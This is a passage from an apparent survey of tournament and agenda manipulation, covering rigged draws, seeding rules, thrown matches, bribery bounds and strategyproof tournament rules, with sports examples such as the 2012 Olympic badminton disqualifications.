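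A superking, whose rivals each lose to at least log₂ n of the favourite's helpers, always has a winning draw with two seeds but not necessarily with four. Manurangsi and Suksompong therefore define an *ultraking*, whose rivals each lose to at least n/2 of the helpers and who has a winning draw for any number of seeds. The n/2 requirement can't be lowered. If half the players are seeds, every seed plays an unseeded opponent in the first round. Suppose the favourite is a seed who beats all n/2 − 1 other seeds but loses to every unseeded player. The favourite then goes out in the first round, even if every unseeded player loses to all n/2 − 1 helpers.

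Seeds make much less difference in a large field with random upsets. When the weaker player in every pair has at least a 160 ln n / n chance of winning, every player is likely to have a valid winning draw, even if half the field are seeds. This threshold has the same form as the one without seeds, but a larger constant.

To see why, suppose the favourite is unseeded. The organiser first finds a winning draw for the favourite among the n/2 unseeded players. She then adds a first round in which every unseeded player meets a seed and wins. She puts the top two seeds in opposite halves, the next two in the remaining quarters, the next four in the remaining eighths, and so on, with some choice at each step about which seed goes where. Manurangsi and Suksompong show that, with enough upsets, she can probably place each seed in a part of the bracket that contains an unseeded player who beats that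 seed. No seeds remain after the first round, so the seeding rules no longer restrict the draw. The theorem first applies at 4,096 players, with an upset rate of about 32%, so it does not cover a tournament the size of Wimbledon.

Finding a winning draw also remains NP-complete for any fixed number of seeds and when half the players are seeds. The proof for four seeds starts with a hard tournament of n players, including the favourite f, and adds two groups of newcomers, one of n players and one of 2n. Each group has a leader who beats all its other members. The newcomers beat all the original players, except that f beats the two leaders. The top two seeds are f and the leader of the larger group. The other two are the leader of the smaller group and an ordinary member of the larger one.

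The seeding rules keep both leaders out of f's quarter. If any other newcomer is in that quarter, a newcomer wins it, because no original player can beat those newcomers. Player f can therefore win only if the quarter consists of exactly the original players and f wins the original tournament. The leaders can then win the rest of the bracket and lose to f. However, the exact method that takes about 2^n steps also works with seeds, so protecting seeds doesn't worsen the best known guarantee on running time.

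### Rules of thumb

An organiser doesn't need an exact method if a simple one usually finds a good draw. Hazon, Dunne and colleagues (2008), in *How to Rig Elections and Competitions*, tested several simple methods for an organiser who knows only the probability of each result and has no seeding rules to follow. The main ones were:

- *Best win* chooses one intended opponent for the favourite in each round, from the players the favourite is most likely to beat. It then does the same for each of those opponents, and so on down the tree.
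- *Far adversary* lists the players from the most to the least dangerous for the favourite, puts the favourite at the end, and fills the leaves in that order.
- *Local search* starts from random draws and swaps players to look for improvements.

The earlier example has a favourite F, a weak player W, a middling player M and a strong player S. Far adversary puts them in the order S, M, W, F, so S plays M and W plays F. This draw is the best of the three.

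Hazon and colleagues tested the methods on randomly generated tables of probabilities and on records of NBA basketball teams and the top 13 male tennis players. For balanced trees, they compared the best draw that any method found with the true optimum wherever they could compute it. On the random tables, the best draw found gave the favourite, on average, 96% of the highest possible chance of winning and more than four times the chance under a random order. For 13 NBA teams, it gave the favourite 99% of the highest possible chance.

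The methods did much worse in tennis, where they reached only 61% of the optimum. Hazon and colleagues suggest that the tennis table is harder because it contains many very high probabilities. Even so, the result was almost five times the chance under a random order, so an organiser using these methods would have distorted the tournament a great deal.

For ladder-shaped agendas, Hazon and colleagues also tried a shortcut that treats every probability of at least one half as a certain win and then uses the fast method for fixed results. It did very badly, because a plan that needs a long series of matches to go as planned, each with a 55% chance, will usually fail.

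### Which rules protect best

Russell and van Beek, in *An Empirical Study of Seeding Manipulations and Their Prevention* (2011), added realistic seeding rules. They consider four things that the rules can take out of the organiser's hands:

- the ranking of the teams
- the arrangement, meaning which ranks go on which leaves
- the pools, which are sections of the bracket whose teams play one another first
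- the order in which the winners of the pools meet.

When the rules leave the ranking open, Russell and van Beek let the organiser move a team by only one place, which can still change all its opponents. In a standard pool of 16, the eighth-ranked team can meet the top team in the second round, but the seventh-ranked team can't meet it until the last match of the pool.

There are 16 combinations of these restrictions, but some of them allow exactly the same draws, which leaves nine families:

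| What the rules fix | Examples given in 2011 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Local and amateur sport |
| Arrangement | College basketball, football World Cup |
| Arrangement and pools | Tennis, if one treats it as a single pool |
| Arrangement, pools and pool order | Tennis |
| All four | Playoffs in American football, basketball and ice hockey |
| Pools; pools and pool order; arrangement and ranking; or everything except pool order | None known |

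To generate realistic results, Russell and van Beek used every game from the college basketball championships of 1985 to 2009, and matches from the Grand Slam tennis tournaments of 2000 to 2010. For each gap in rank, they estimated how often the lower-ranked side won. In tennis, they grouped the ranks in eights to smooth out small differences, and the upset rate depended surprisingly little on the gap. They then used these estimates, allowing for their errors, to generate random tournaments of 16 to 256 teams.

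For an organiser who knows every result in advance, a constraint solver searched for the tree of victories. The solver fills in the tree step by step and abandons a partial solution as soon as it breaks a condition. It also checks that each player still has enough beatable opponents to fill the places below them. Further conditions enforce the seeding rules. Most cases took a few seconds, and a few ran out of time, all under the college basketball rules.

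For an organiser who knows only probabilities, Russell and van Beek adapted the best-win method to consider only opponents the rules allow. Here are their averages for 64 teams with basketball upset rates, with four teams at each rank from 1 to 16.

| What the rules fix | Rank 1 can win | Rank 8 can win | Rank 16 can win | Gain for rank 1 with probabilities only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.5 points |
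| Pools | 99% | 98% | 40% | 4.2 points |
| Arrangement (college basketball) | 100% | 100% | 16% | 2.1 points |
| Arrangement, pools and pool order (tennis) | 85% | 17% | 0% | 0.6 points |

The middle columns give the share of teams that an organiser could make champion if they could foresee every upset. The last column gives the average increase, in percentage points, in a team's chance of winning the tournament compared with a fair seeding. The gain for teams of rank 8 was at most 1.6 points, and for teams of rank 16 it was too small to show up under any of the rules.

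Under the loosest rules, when match results were certain, the organiser's power grew with the size of the field. The weakest team could win 32% of the tournaments with 16 teams, 87% of those with 32, and all of those with 64 or more. When the organiser knew only probabilities, a larger field reduced her power, because the favourite needed to win more uncertain matches. The top team's gain fell from 11.9 points with 16 teams to 5.9 with 256.

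Tennis upset rates gave weaker players more opportunities. Under the tennis seeding rules, an organiser who knew every result in advance could make 47% of the players of rank 8 win a 64-player tournament, and 8% of those of rank 16. When she knew only the probability of each result, the gain for the top rank was again just 0.6 points.

Russell and van Beek recommend starting with a fixed arrangement and adding other restrictions where possible, and say that pools alone offer little protection. This is fair if the organiser knows the results, but when she knew only their probabilities, pools more than halved the top team's gain in a field of 64. With 16 teams they made almost no difference, because there was only one pool.

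The gains are probably underestimates, because best win doesn't always find the best draw. The tennis rows also model a stricter competition than a real Grand Slam, because every player's place in the model depends on rank, while a Grand Slam restricts only its 32 seeds. Russell and van Beek report that a computer program placed the other 96 players, and point out that somebody could have written it to manipulate the draw.

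Fixing everything also has drawbacks. If geography determines the pools, the two best teams may meet long before the semi-finals, which bring in much of the money. A random draw avoids giving an official the choice, but it can produce matches that nobody wants so early, and someone can rig the draw.

### Thirteen real tournaments

In *Empirical Evaluation of Real World Tournaments*, Mattei and Walsh used real head-to-head results instead of results generated from upset rates. They built 13 tournament graphs, each with 16 players or teams. Six graphs came from the German Bundesliga, six from the English Premier League and one from men's tennis.

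Mattei and Walsh counted one football team as beating another if it scored more goals over their two league matches that season, with away goals as the tie-breaker. In tennis, they counted a player as beating an opponent if he had won more than half of their matches by 1 February 2014. If two players had a level record or had never met, they counted the higher-ranked player as the winner. This made Rafael Nadal a Condorcet winner, so they removed him and used the players ranked 2 to 17.

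A standard constraint solver found a winning draw for every player who had one and proved that the rest had none. It also counted all the winning draws, out of 638,512,875:

| Player | Rank | Share of draws won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roger Federer | 6 | 50.2% |
| Novak Djokovic | 2 | 27.4% |
| Andy Murray | 4 | 22.1% |
| The other 13 players together | 3, 5 and 7–17 | 0.3% |

Three of the 13, Tommy Haas, Nicolás Almagro and Fabio Fognini, couldn't win any draw. John Isner could win only 25 draws. An organiser who tried 10,000 random draws would have about a 0.04% chance of finding one of those 25, but the solver found one after considering six choices. For the hardest team in any of the 13 datasets, the solver had to consider 433 choices.

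The result shows that NP-hardness gives a small tournament little protection from manipulation, though an organiser with 16 players could try every draw anyway. The small number of choices is better evidence that larger real tournaments might be easy too, because it means the solver was exploiting regularities in the results. Some of that regularity may have come from how Mattei and Walsh filled gaps in the tennis records. They gave every unplayed or level match to the higher-ranked player, which removes upsets, and fields with few upsets are easier to solve. The football data don't have this problem and were also easy. Mattei and Walsh doubt that their simple method would work for Wimbledon's 128 players.

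They also tested the Condorcet random model, in which the weaker player has the same chance p of winning every match. For each dataset they calculated every team's chance of winning a randomly drawn bracket, and compared these chances with the model's for values of p up to 50%. In most datasets they could reject any p below about 13% or above about 42%, and no dataset supported a model in which every match is a coin toss.

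For values in between, the fit was still imperfect. In the 2014 Bundesliga data, the model fit best at p = 30%, although the average upset probability was 37%. A smooth curve fitted to the real chances gives the median team a 1.7% chance of winning a random knockout, compared with 3.4% in the best version of the model, so the real league was more unequal than the model. Mattei and Walsh conclude that the model doesn't generate realistic data, but they fitted these curves to only one of the 13 datasets. The test they used to choose the type of curve also has a p-value of 0.46, which is far from significant by the usual standard. Their evidence shows that a single upset rate is too crude, as one would expect from basketball, but it doesn't show which model should replace it.

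### Bias in real seeding

A draw can be open to manipulation without anyone having manipulated it. The best-known evidence of actual bias comes from a 2010 study by Coleman, DuMond and Lynch of the college basketball committee's selection and seeding decisions. According to Russell and van Beek, the three researchers found bias and attributed it partly to a gap between teams' perceived and actual strength.

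Bias of this kind could come from members who honestly overrate certain teams, but the conflict-of-interest rules only cover members' ties to a college or team. Members can't vote for a college they represent or be in the room for its seeding. They must also sit out the discussion of a team if a close relative plays for it or coaches it. These rules wouldn't correct an impression that all 12 members share, and seeding a team one place too high or too low can decide whether it meets the best side in its region early or late.

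Any measure of bias also depends on the ranking the researcher takes as correct. A committee that considers injuries, for example, will rank teams differently from a formula that uses only results. Choices that should be random are easier to check, but only over several tournaments. Russell and van Beek suggest looking for a team that is repeatedly placed in a different pool from its strongest opponents.

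### Drawing for the audience

Organisers also have an open reason to care about the draw, because some matches sell more tickets than others. In *How to Make Knockout Tournaments More Popular?*, Chaudhary, Molter and Zehavi (2023) give each possible match a value, which may depend on the round, and look for the draw with the highest total value. They assume that the players have a strict order of strength, so the strongest player always wins the tournament and the draw affects only which matches are played.

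Suppose A is the strongest of four players, followed by B, C and D. B against C is a local derby worth 5, A against B is worth 4, and every other match is worth 1. If A plays D and B plays C in the first round, the organiser gets the derby and then A against B in the final, and the three matches are worth 10 in total. Each of the other two draws gives a total of 6.

In general this problem is NP-hard, even if every match is worth either 0 or 1. But if the values don't depend on the round, the organiser can quickly find a draw worth at least 1/log₂ n of the maximum, where n is the number of players. The best draw has log₂ n rounds, so at least one round must contribute that share of the total. No player appears twice in that round, so the most valuable way to pair up the whole field is worth at least as much. A fast method can find this pairing, and the organiser can use it as the first round.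 With 128 players, this guarantees at least one seventh of the best possible total.

She can do better if the value of each match equals its winner's popularity. When players are either popular or unpopular, a greedy method finds the best draw in time proportional to the number of players. With more levels of popularity, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in a measure of how much the popularity ranking differs from the strength ranking. Chaudhary and colleagues expect the two rankings to be similar in practice, because fans tend to like players who win.

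## Thrown matches, bribes and strategic entry

Players can change results by losing on purpose. A player who throws a match in a pure knockout can't win the title, but may do it to help an ally or in return for a bribe.

### Throwing matches in a fixed bracket

Russell and Walsh (2009), in *Manipulating Tournaments in Cup and Round Robin Competitions*, assume that the draw is fixed and that a coalition knows who would beat whom. Its members can change results only by throwing matches they would have won. Their method adapts one that Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang devised for voters who misreport their preferences under a known agenda.

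The coalition works up the bracket from the leaves. For each match, it notes who could win and how many thrown matches that would take. For a given player and opponent, it adds up three numbers:

- the fewest throws that bring the player to this match
- the fewest throws that bring the opponent to it
- one if the opponent has to throw the match itself, and zero otherwise.

It then chooses the opponent with the smallest total.

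Suppose eight players meet in the first round as f–a, b–c, d–e and g–h, and the winners of the first two matches meet in one semi-final. Player f beats a, c and e but loses to b and g. Player b beats c, and d beats e. Player g beats d and h but loses to e. Only b and d are willing to throw matches for f.

| Part of the bracket | Possible winners, with the fewest throws |
| --- | --- |
| f–a | f (0) |
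| b–c | b (0), c (1) |
| d–e | d (0), e (1) |
| g–h | g (0) |
| First semi-final | b (0), f (1) |
| Second semi-final | g (0), e (1) |

In the final, f would lose to g but beat e, so f needs two thrown matches. Player b has to lose to c or to f, and d has to lose to e. The loss by d helps f even though they never meet, because e is the only player in d's half who can beat g.

The number of steps grows only with the number of pairs, as it does when calculating a player's chance of the title. A coalition that only wants to stop one player from winning can check whether it could make anyone else win. Working out whether a coalition can manipulate a league is equally easy if each match shares out a fixed number of points, as in chess. It is NP-complete under other scoring systems, such as football's three points for a win and one each for a draw.

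### Deciding round by round

When results are uncertain, a coalition can do better by waiting to see who survives before deciding which matches to throw. Suppose f is sure to reach the final of a 16-player bracket. In the other half, f's ally c plays d in the quarter-finals. Player c can beat d, and would throw the final to f. Player g, also in that half, has a 50% chance of surviving the first round. If g survives, g will reach the semi-final and would beat c there but lose to d. Player g would also beat f in the final. If g goes out, either c or d would win the semi-final. Player f has an even chance against d. The coalition therefore does best if c throws the quarter-final to d only when g survives. Player f then has a 75% chance of winning the tournament, compared with 50% if c commits to winning or losing the quarter-final before the first round.

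If c decides in advance to beat d, f wins only when g is eliminated, which happens half the time. If c decides in advance to lose to d, f always meets d in the final and wins half the time. But if c waits for the first-round results and throws the match against d only if g is still in the tournament, f wins 75% of the time.

*Adaptive Manipulation for Coalitions in Knockout Tournaments* shows that planning such a strategy can be extremely hard. Solving an NP problem means determining whether some choice works. The coalition must determine whether it has a choice in this round that, however the other matches turn out, leaves it with a choice that works in the next round, and so on. Each additional alternation between choice and chance gives a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than the last. Together these classes form the *polynomial hierarchy*, and the coalition's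 problem is at least as hard as every problem in it.

The proof uses small sections of the bracket in which one coalition member can decide who advances. Each decision makes one statement in a logic puzzle true or false, and random results determine the other statements. The favourite is certain to win only if the coalition can solve the puzzle whatever the random results are.

A balanced bracket has to double in size to gain a round, but an unbalanced tree can need only one more player, so the proof can build a longer chain of decisions into it. With unbalanced trees, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. When results are uncertain, the problem is NP-hard even if the coalition has to choose all its throws before the tournament. Mattei and colleagues had left the complexity of this version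 open.

Finding the best strategy is much easier for small coalitions. It takes polynomial time for any fixed number of members, although the exponent grows with that number. The members also don't need to write out the whole strategy, because they can work out which matches to throw one round at a time, after seeing the earlier results. The hardness results therefore protect mainly against large coalitions, which are also the most likely to be discovered.

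### Bribes and the draw together

Suppose the organiser chooses the draw and can also bribe players to lose. The result of each match is again certain unless she changes it with a bribe. In a knockout tournament with n players, she can make anyone win with log₂ n bribes by paying every opponent that player meets. With 128 players, seven bribes are enough.

The organiser can often manage with fewer bribes. *Winning a Tournament by Any Means Necessary* (Gupta, Roy and colleagues) shows that she never needs to bribe anyone in a match that doesn't involve the favourite f. Suppose a plan includes bribes in a section of the bracket whose winner will later meet f. She can cancel them and let that section play out honestly. If f beats the new winner, she has saved money. If not, she bribes the new winner to lose to f, which costs no more than the bribes she cancelled. This works only if everyone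 will take a bribe. In the eight-player example, g refused to throw matches, so the coalition had to work around g.

So f can win with ℓ bribes if and only if f can win an honest bracket of n/2^ℓ players chosen from the field. The organiser puts this bracket in one section of the draw, arranges the other players however she likes, and bribes any of f's ℓ later opponents who would otherwise beat f. With 128 players and two bribes, f only has to win a bracket of 32.

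When a strict ranking predicts every match, f can win such a bracket only if everyone else in it is weaker. The number of bribes then depends only on f's rank. With 128 players it is:

| Favourite's rank | Bribes needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2–65 | 1 |
| 66–97 | 2 |
| 98–113 | 3 |
| 114–121 | 4 |
| 122–125 | 5 |
| 126–127 | 6 |
| 128 | 7 |

In a 128-player knockout, an organiser can make a chosen player win with a single bribe if at least 63 of the others are weaker. The organiser puts 63 weaker players in the chosen player's half of the bracket and pays the winner of the other half to lose the final.

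With irregular results, finding the smaller bracket is hard in general. Kim and Williams proved that the problem is NP-hard if the organiser can make at most a fixed fraction of log₂ n bribes, even 99%. Suppose she can make two bribes, and 192 newcomers who beat all the original players join a hard tournament of 64, making 256 players. Then f still has to win an honest bracket of 64. If it contained any newcomer, a newcomer would win it, so it must consist of exactly the original players. The bribes only get f through the two extra rounds, so the organiser still has to solve the original problem.

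Gupta and colleagues' exact algorithm searches for the tree of victories with f's ℓ largest branches cut off. Those branches can be separate trees because bribes will connect them to f. The search takes about 2^n steps and little memory, as it does without bribes. A second version, adapted from Ramanujan and Szeider's method, is fast when there are few upsets.

Bribing only the players who will meet the favourite makes the payments depend on the draw, and this may look suspicious. In *Bribery in Balanced Knockout Tournaments*, Konicki and Williams (2019) therefore studied bribing the highest-ranked players instead, using the random model where every weaker player has the same chance of an upset. If a suitable multiple of log n top players agree to lose to the favourite, the organiser can almost always find a winning draw quickly, whatever the upset rate and whoever the favourite is. The bribes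 make the favourite a king, and every remaining rival is likely to lose to at least log₂ n of the bribed players.

The approach is expensive. For 1,024 players, the bound requires about 118 bribes to keep the risk of failure below one in a thousand. The favourite plays only ten matches, so most of the bribed players never have to keep their promise.

Konicki and Williams also considered bribes that only slightly lower a player's chance of winning a match. Given a price for each bribe and a fixed budget, it is NP-complete to decide whether the organiser can make her favourite certain to win, even if the original probabilities are fully consistent with an order of strength. The complexity of that case without bribery is still open.

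### Why a group stage can reward losing

Many competitions begin with groups in which everyone plays everyone else, then use the group standings to fill the knockout bracket. A competitor can lose a group match without being eliminated, and the loss can lead to an easier place in the bracket.

Suppose the top two teams in each of two groups reach the semi-finals, where each group winner plays the other group's runner-up. The strongest team, S, has unexpectedly finished second in its group. Team x has already qualified from the other group, and its last match decides whether it finishes first or second. Team x has a 20% chance of beating S and a 70% chance of beating anyone else, while S beats every other team 90% of the time. If x finishes first, it plays S in the semi-final and has a 14% chance of winning the tournament. If it finishes second, its chance of winning rises to 17.5%, because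 S might lose before they meet. Its chance of reaching the final rises from 20% to 70%.

Sweden's ice hockey team faced a similar choice at the 2006 Olympics, according to Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin's *The “No Justice in the Universe” Phenomenon*. Beating Slovakia in the last group match would have guaranteed Sweden at least second place. Sweden lost 3–0, finished third, and so played Switzerland instead of Canada in the quarter-finals. It later won the gold medal. Peter Forsberg, one of its stars, seemed to admit in 2011 that the team had lost on purpose, though people still dispute what he meant.

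The best-known case is the women's badminton doubles at the 2012 London Olympics. Yu Yang and Wang Xiaoli of China played Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na of South Korea after both pairs had qualified for the knockout stage. BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012) reported that both pairs knew the winners would face another Chinese pair, Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei. If Yu and Wang lost, the two Chinese pairs could meet only in the final, so losing suited both Yu and Wang and the Chinese team. No rally in the first game lasted more than four shots, and the Koreans won in 23 minutes.

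A second Korean pair then played an Indonesian pair in a similar way. Both pairs had already qualified, and the group winner would have to play Yu and Wang, the world champions. The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs for "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and for conduct harmful to the sport (BWF, *London 2012*, 2012). Yu said that she and Wang had wanted to save energy for the knockout rounds, another reason a qualified pair might not try.

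The federation kept the group stage but changed the draw for the 2016 Olympics, according to Associated Press' *Badminton reacts to scandal with draw change* (2012). Under the rules in BWF's *Mechanics of the Olympic Draw* (2016), a second draw after the group stage decided which group winner each runner-up would play and kept pairs from the same group apart. A pair could no longer choose its next opponent by finishing second, but it could still prefer second place, for example if the strongest pairs in the other groups had also finished second, since runners-up didn't meet each other in the quarter-finals.

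Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, proved that if the top two teams in each group advance, no format that meets several reasonable conditions can guarantee that a team never improves its prospects by losing. The theorem doesn't establish how often losing would help.

Scheduling the final group matches at the same time removes some opportunities for manipulation. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany and Austria stopped trying once West Germany led 1–0, because that score was enough for both teams to qualify. FIFA then had the last matches in each group start together, so that teams no longer know the other result in advance. Pauly has shown that teams can still have a reason to lose under this arrangement (University of Groningen, 2014).

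A player can benefit from losing a match even when first and second place are worth the same. Krumer, Megidish and Sela (2020), in *Strategic Manipulations in Round-Robin Tournaments*, studied a group of four equally able players who compete for two identical prizes and choose how much effort to put into each match. Depending on the first-round results, a player may expect a better overall payoff from losing in the second round.

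### When the top seed has the harder draw

In the examples so far, a strong competitor had finished unexpectedly low. *What Is the Correct Way to Seed a Knockout Tournament?* (Schwenk, 2000) showed that a better player can be worse off even when the seeding reflects everyone's true strength. Hegarty and colleagues report that Schwenk found an eight-player case in which, under the standard order, the second seed is more likely to win than the first.

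A simple set of probabilities produces the same effect. Players 1 and 2 always beat players 6, 7 and 8. Player 1 beats each of players 2 to 5 55% of the time. Player 2 has an even chance against players 3, 4 and 5, and all matches among players 3 to 8 are also even. These probabilities are consistent with the ranking, and player 1 is clearly the best.

In the standard order, player 1 plays either player 4 or player 5 in the semi-final and has a 55% chance of beating either one. Player 2 is equally likely to play player 3 or player 6, always beats player 6, and has a 75% chance of reaching the final. Player 1 has about a 30% chance of winning the tournament, and player 2 has about a 35% chance.

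If the two swapped places, player 1's chance would rise to about 43%. When an earlier stage decides the seeding, player 1 would therefore benefit from losing a match there and becoming the second seed.

A completely random draw would remove the disadvantage, but the best players might meet in the first round. Schwenk proposed a compromise, *cohort randomized seeding*, which keeps the broad shape of the standard order but adds enough randomness that a better player never has a smaller chance of winning than a worse one. He told Hegarty and colleagues that no major competition had adopted it.

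Hegarty and colleagues proved that, for any number of players from three up, a tournament can be unfair in this sense even if its rules treat all players alike and never reward a defeat. For example, let a random draw choose one of three players to sit out while the other two play each other twice. If one of them wins both matches, that player wins the title. Otherwise, the player who sat out wins it. Nobody can gain by losing a match. Suppose player 1 always beats player 3, and the other two pairs are evenly matched. Player 2 is better than player 3, because they are even against each other and player 2 does better against player 1. But player 2 wins the title with probability 1/6 and player 3 with probability 1/4. Player 3 can win the title by sitting out, if players 1 and 2 split their matches, whereas player 2 cannot, because player 1 always beats player 3 twice.

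### Choosing whom to enter

Parties and national teams can influence a knockout by choosing whom to enter. Lisowski, Ramanujan and Turrini (2022), in *Equilibrium Computation For Knockout Tournaments Played By Groups*, study knockouts in which each group nominates one member for a fixed draw. A set of nominations is *stable*, or a Nash equilibrium, if no losing group could have won by changing only its own nominee.

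Sometimes no pair of nominations is stable. Suppose the Red party can nominate Ann or Bea, and the Blue party can nominate Carl or Dan. Majorities prefer Ann to Carl, Carl to Bea, Bea to Dan, and Dan to Ann. Whichever two the parties nominate, the losing party would have won with its other candidate.

Nominations are stable if no losing party has another member who would beat every opponent on the way to the title. This is easy to check, because with 16 parties a nominee would face only four opponents. Finding stable nominations is harder, because each party's best choice depends on the others' choices. Lisowski and colleagues give a method whose running time is n raised to a multiple of log ℓ, for n possible nominees in ℓ parties. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2^n. For each section of the bracket, the method tracks the later opponents that a replacement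 nominee would have to beat.

If parties also care about how far they progress, finding stable nominations takes only polynomial time, but such nominations are less likely to exist. They can be stable only if every first-round winner beats everyone the losing party could have nominated. When parties care only about winning the tournament, a first-round loser has no reason to switch to a member who would win that match but not the tournament.

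The same running-time bounds apply if parties can choose a different nominee for each opponent. When progress counts in that version, there may be several stable sets of choices, but the same parties advance from each round in all of them.

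## Tournament and voting rules that limit manipulation

An organiser who has to draw lots can't choose the bracket, and each player's chance of the title is the share of possible draws in which that player wins. In Mattei and Walsh's tennis field, an organiser who chose the bracket could make John Isner champion, but a random draw would give him a chance of about one in 25 million.

A random bracket makes the result depend more on luck, which protected seeds reduce but don't remove. It can also produce a champion who isn't a king, meaning that some other player would beat both the champion and everyone the champion can beat.

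### Voting without a chosen order

A committee can prevent the chair from choosing the order of votes by fixing it in advance, but a member who knows the order can draft proposals to suit it. If the order is drawn at random, some proposals still get a better position, but chance decides which ones.

Altman and Klienberg (2010), in *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections*, compare a random order with methods that use all the pairwise results at once. Take the earlier graph in which p beats q and r, q beats r and s, r beats s, and s beats p. If members vote sincerely, rules that involve a lottery give the four options these chances:

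| Rule | p | q | r | s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amendment procedure in random order | 42% | 25% | 8% | 25% |
| Random balanced bracket | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal lottery over the top cycle | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |

The last two rules need no order or bracket. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the *maximal lottery* through a game. Two people each secretly name an option, and the one whose option beats the other's wins. The maximal lottery is the set of probabilities with which a perfect player would name each option. Every tournament graph has exactly one, and a computer can find it quickly. Option r has zero probability because q does at least as well as r against every option.

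A committee that dislikes lotteries can use the *Copeland rule*, which elects the option with the most pairwise wins. Here p and q tie with two wins each, so a chair who breaks ties would still choose the winner.

Order-free methods need a result for every pair of options, so ten options require 45 votes instead of nine, unless members submit full rankings. These methods don't stop a chair from deciding which options reach the vote, and members can still gain by misreporting their preferences. *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament* (Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that if at least three options can win and chance plays no part, every rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards misreporting. The paper also mentions that when a rule always elects a Condorcet winner, some voters may get a worse result by voting than by staying at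 home.

### What two colluding players can gain

Random draws don't stop players from fixing matches among themselves. Altman and colleagues look for rules that prevent two kinds of manipulation. A rule is *monotonic* if no player can become the winner by losing a match on purpose, and *pairwise nonmanipulable* if no two players can make one of them the winner by reversing the result of their match.

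An ordinary bracket and the Copeland rule are both monotonic, meaning that a player can't gain the title by losing a match on purpose. But with three or more players, no rule without a lottery can both guarantee the title to an unbeaten player and prevent two players from fixing their match so that one of them gains the title. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat everyone else. At least two of the three don't win the title. One of those two beats the other, and by losing that match on purpose can make the other unbeaten and therefore the champion.

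If the organiser doesn't guarantee the title to an unbeaten player, she can use a rule under which no pair can gain by fixing the match between them and every player has some way to win. Such rules exist for any number of players except three. With four players, a, b, c and d, one such rule uses only a's matches against b and c. If a wins both, a takes the title. If a loses only one, the title goes to whichever of b and c beat a. If a loses both, it goes to d. Under this rule, d could beat everyone and still not win the title.

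Altman and Kleinberg's simpler rule picks one match at random and declares its winner the champion. A match between two coalition members gives the coalition exactly one win however it ends, so no coalition of any size can gain by fixing the result. But an unbeaten player wins the tournament with probability only 2/n, or one in eight in a field of 16. They proved that no rule that treats all players alike can give an unbeaten player a higher guaranteed chance and still fully resist manipulation by groups of three.

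Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, thought that no sports event could succeed if an unbeaten player might not win it. They kept the requirement that an unbeaten player always wins and asked how small the gain from collusion could be.

The cycle of A, B and C gives a lower limit. Let a, b and c be the three players' chances of the title under some rule. Then

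(a + b) + (b + c) + (c + a) = 2(a + b + c) ≤ 2,

so at least one pair has a joint chance of 2/3 or less. By reversing the result of their match, that pair can make one of its members unbeaten, which raises the joint chance to 1. Some pair can therefore always gain at least 1/3.

### Why a random bracket meets the bound

Schneider and colleagues proved that in a randomly drawn balanced bracket, two players who fix their match can raise their joint chance of winning the tournament by at most 1/3. The earlier example with f, x, y and z reaches this limit. Players f, x and y each win one of the three possible draws, so f and x have a joint chance of 2/3. If f, who would normally beat x, agrees to lose to x, then x beats everyone and wins every draw, including the one y would have won. This raises the pair's joint chance to 1.

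In the general proof, each draw in which a fixed match could help the pair corresponds to two draws in which it couldn't. Suppose j would normally beat i but agrees to lose. Losing can help the pair only if i and j meet and j would not have won the title anyway, so at least one later opponent on j's path can beat j. Let k be the last such opponent.

- Swap i's section of the bracket with the equally large section around k. Now j loses to k before meeting i, so the fixed match never takes place.
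- Swap j's section with k's instead. Now j can meet i only in the round where j would have met k. An honest j would beat i and everyone after that, so the pair already has the title if they meet.

Some smaller swaps ensure that no harmless draw is counted twice, so the pair can gain from at most a third of all draws.

This protection holds only until the draw is public. Once f and x know that they have the draw that favours y, fixing their match raises their joint chance from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest releasing the bracket as late as possible, although this inconveniences players and fans and may hurt ticket sales. Organisers could also pair the survivors at random before each round. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, point out that this gives everyone the same chances as a random bracket drawn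 at the start.

Other familiar rules offer much less protection:

| Rule | Largest gain for a pair in a big field |
| --- | --- |
| Most wins | Close to 100 percentage points |
| Equal lottery over the top cycle | Close to 100 points |
| Amendment procedure in random order | At least about 50 points |
| Random balanced bracket | 33 points |

If every player in a league has the same number of wins, any pair can fix their match to give one of them the sole lead. For the random order, Schneider and colleagues use an example with a "superman", who beats everyone except one player, and "kryptonite", who beats superman but loses to everyone else. With 16 players, the two have a 56% chance that one of them wins, and kryptonite can raise it to 100% by losing to superman on purpose. In a balanced bracket of 16, superman can lose only if the two meet in the first round. That happens in one draw out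 of 15, so collusion adds less than seven percentage points to their joint chance of winning.

Schvartzman and colleagues found a rule, *Randomized King-of-the-Hill*, that has the same limit of 1/3 and always selects a king. If one remaining player beats all the others, that player wins. Otherwise, the rule removes a randomly chosen player and everyone that player beats, then repeats the process. The players who can win under it are exactly the Banks set, which is also the set of options a chair can get from strategic voters under the amendment procedure. In a live competition, though, each randomly chosen player would have to play everyone else still in the tournament.

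### Small chances and partly selfish teams

A gain of 1/3 matters more to a pair that started with no chance of winning. In the graph with p, q, r and s, neither r nor s can win a random bracket. If r loses to s on purpose, s wins under one of the three possible draws, so the pair's joint chance rises from zero to 1/3.

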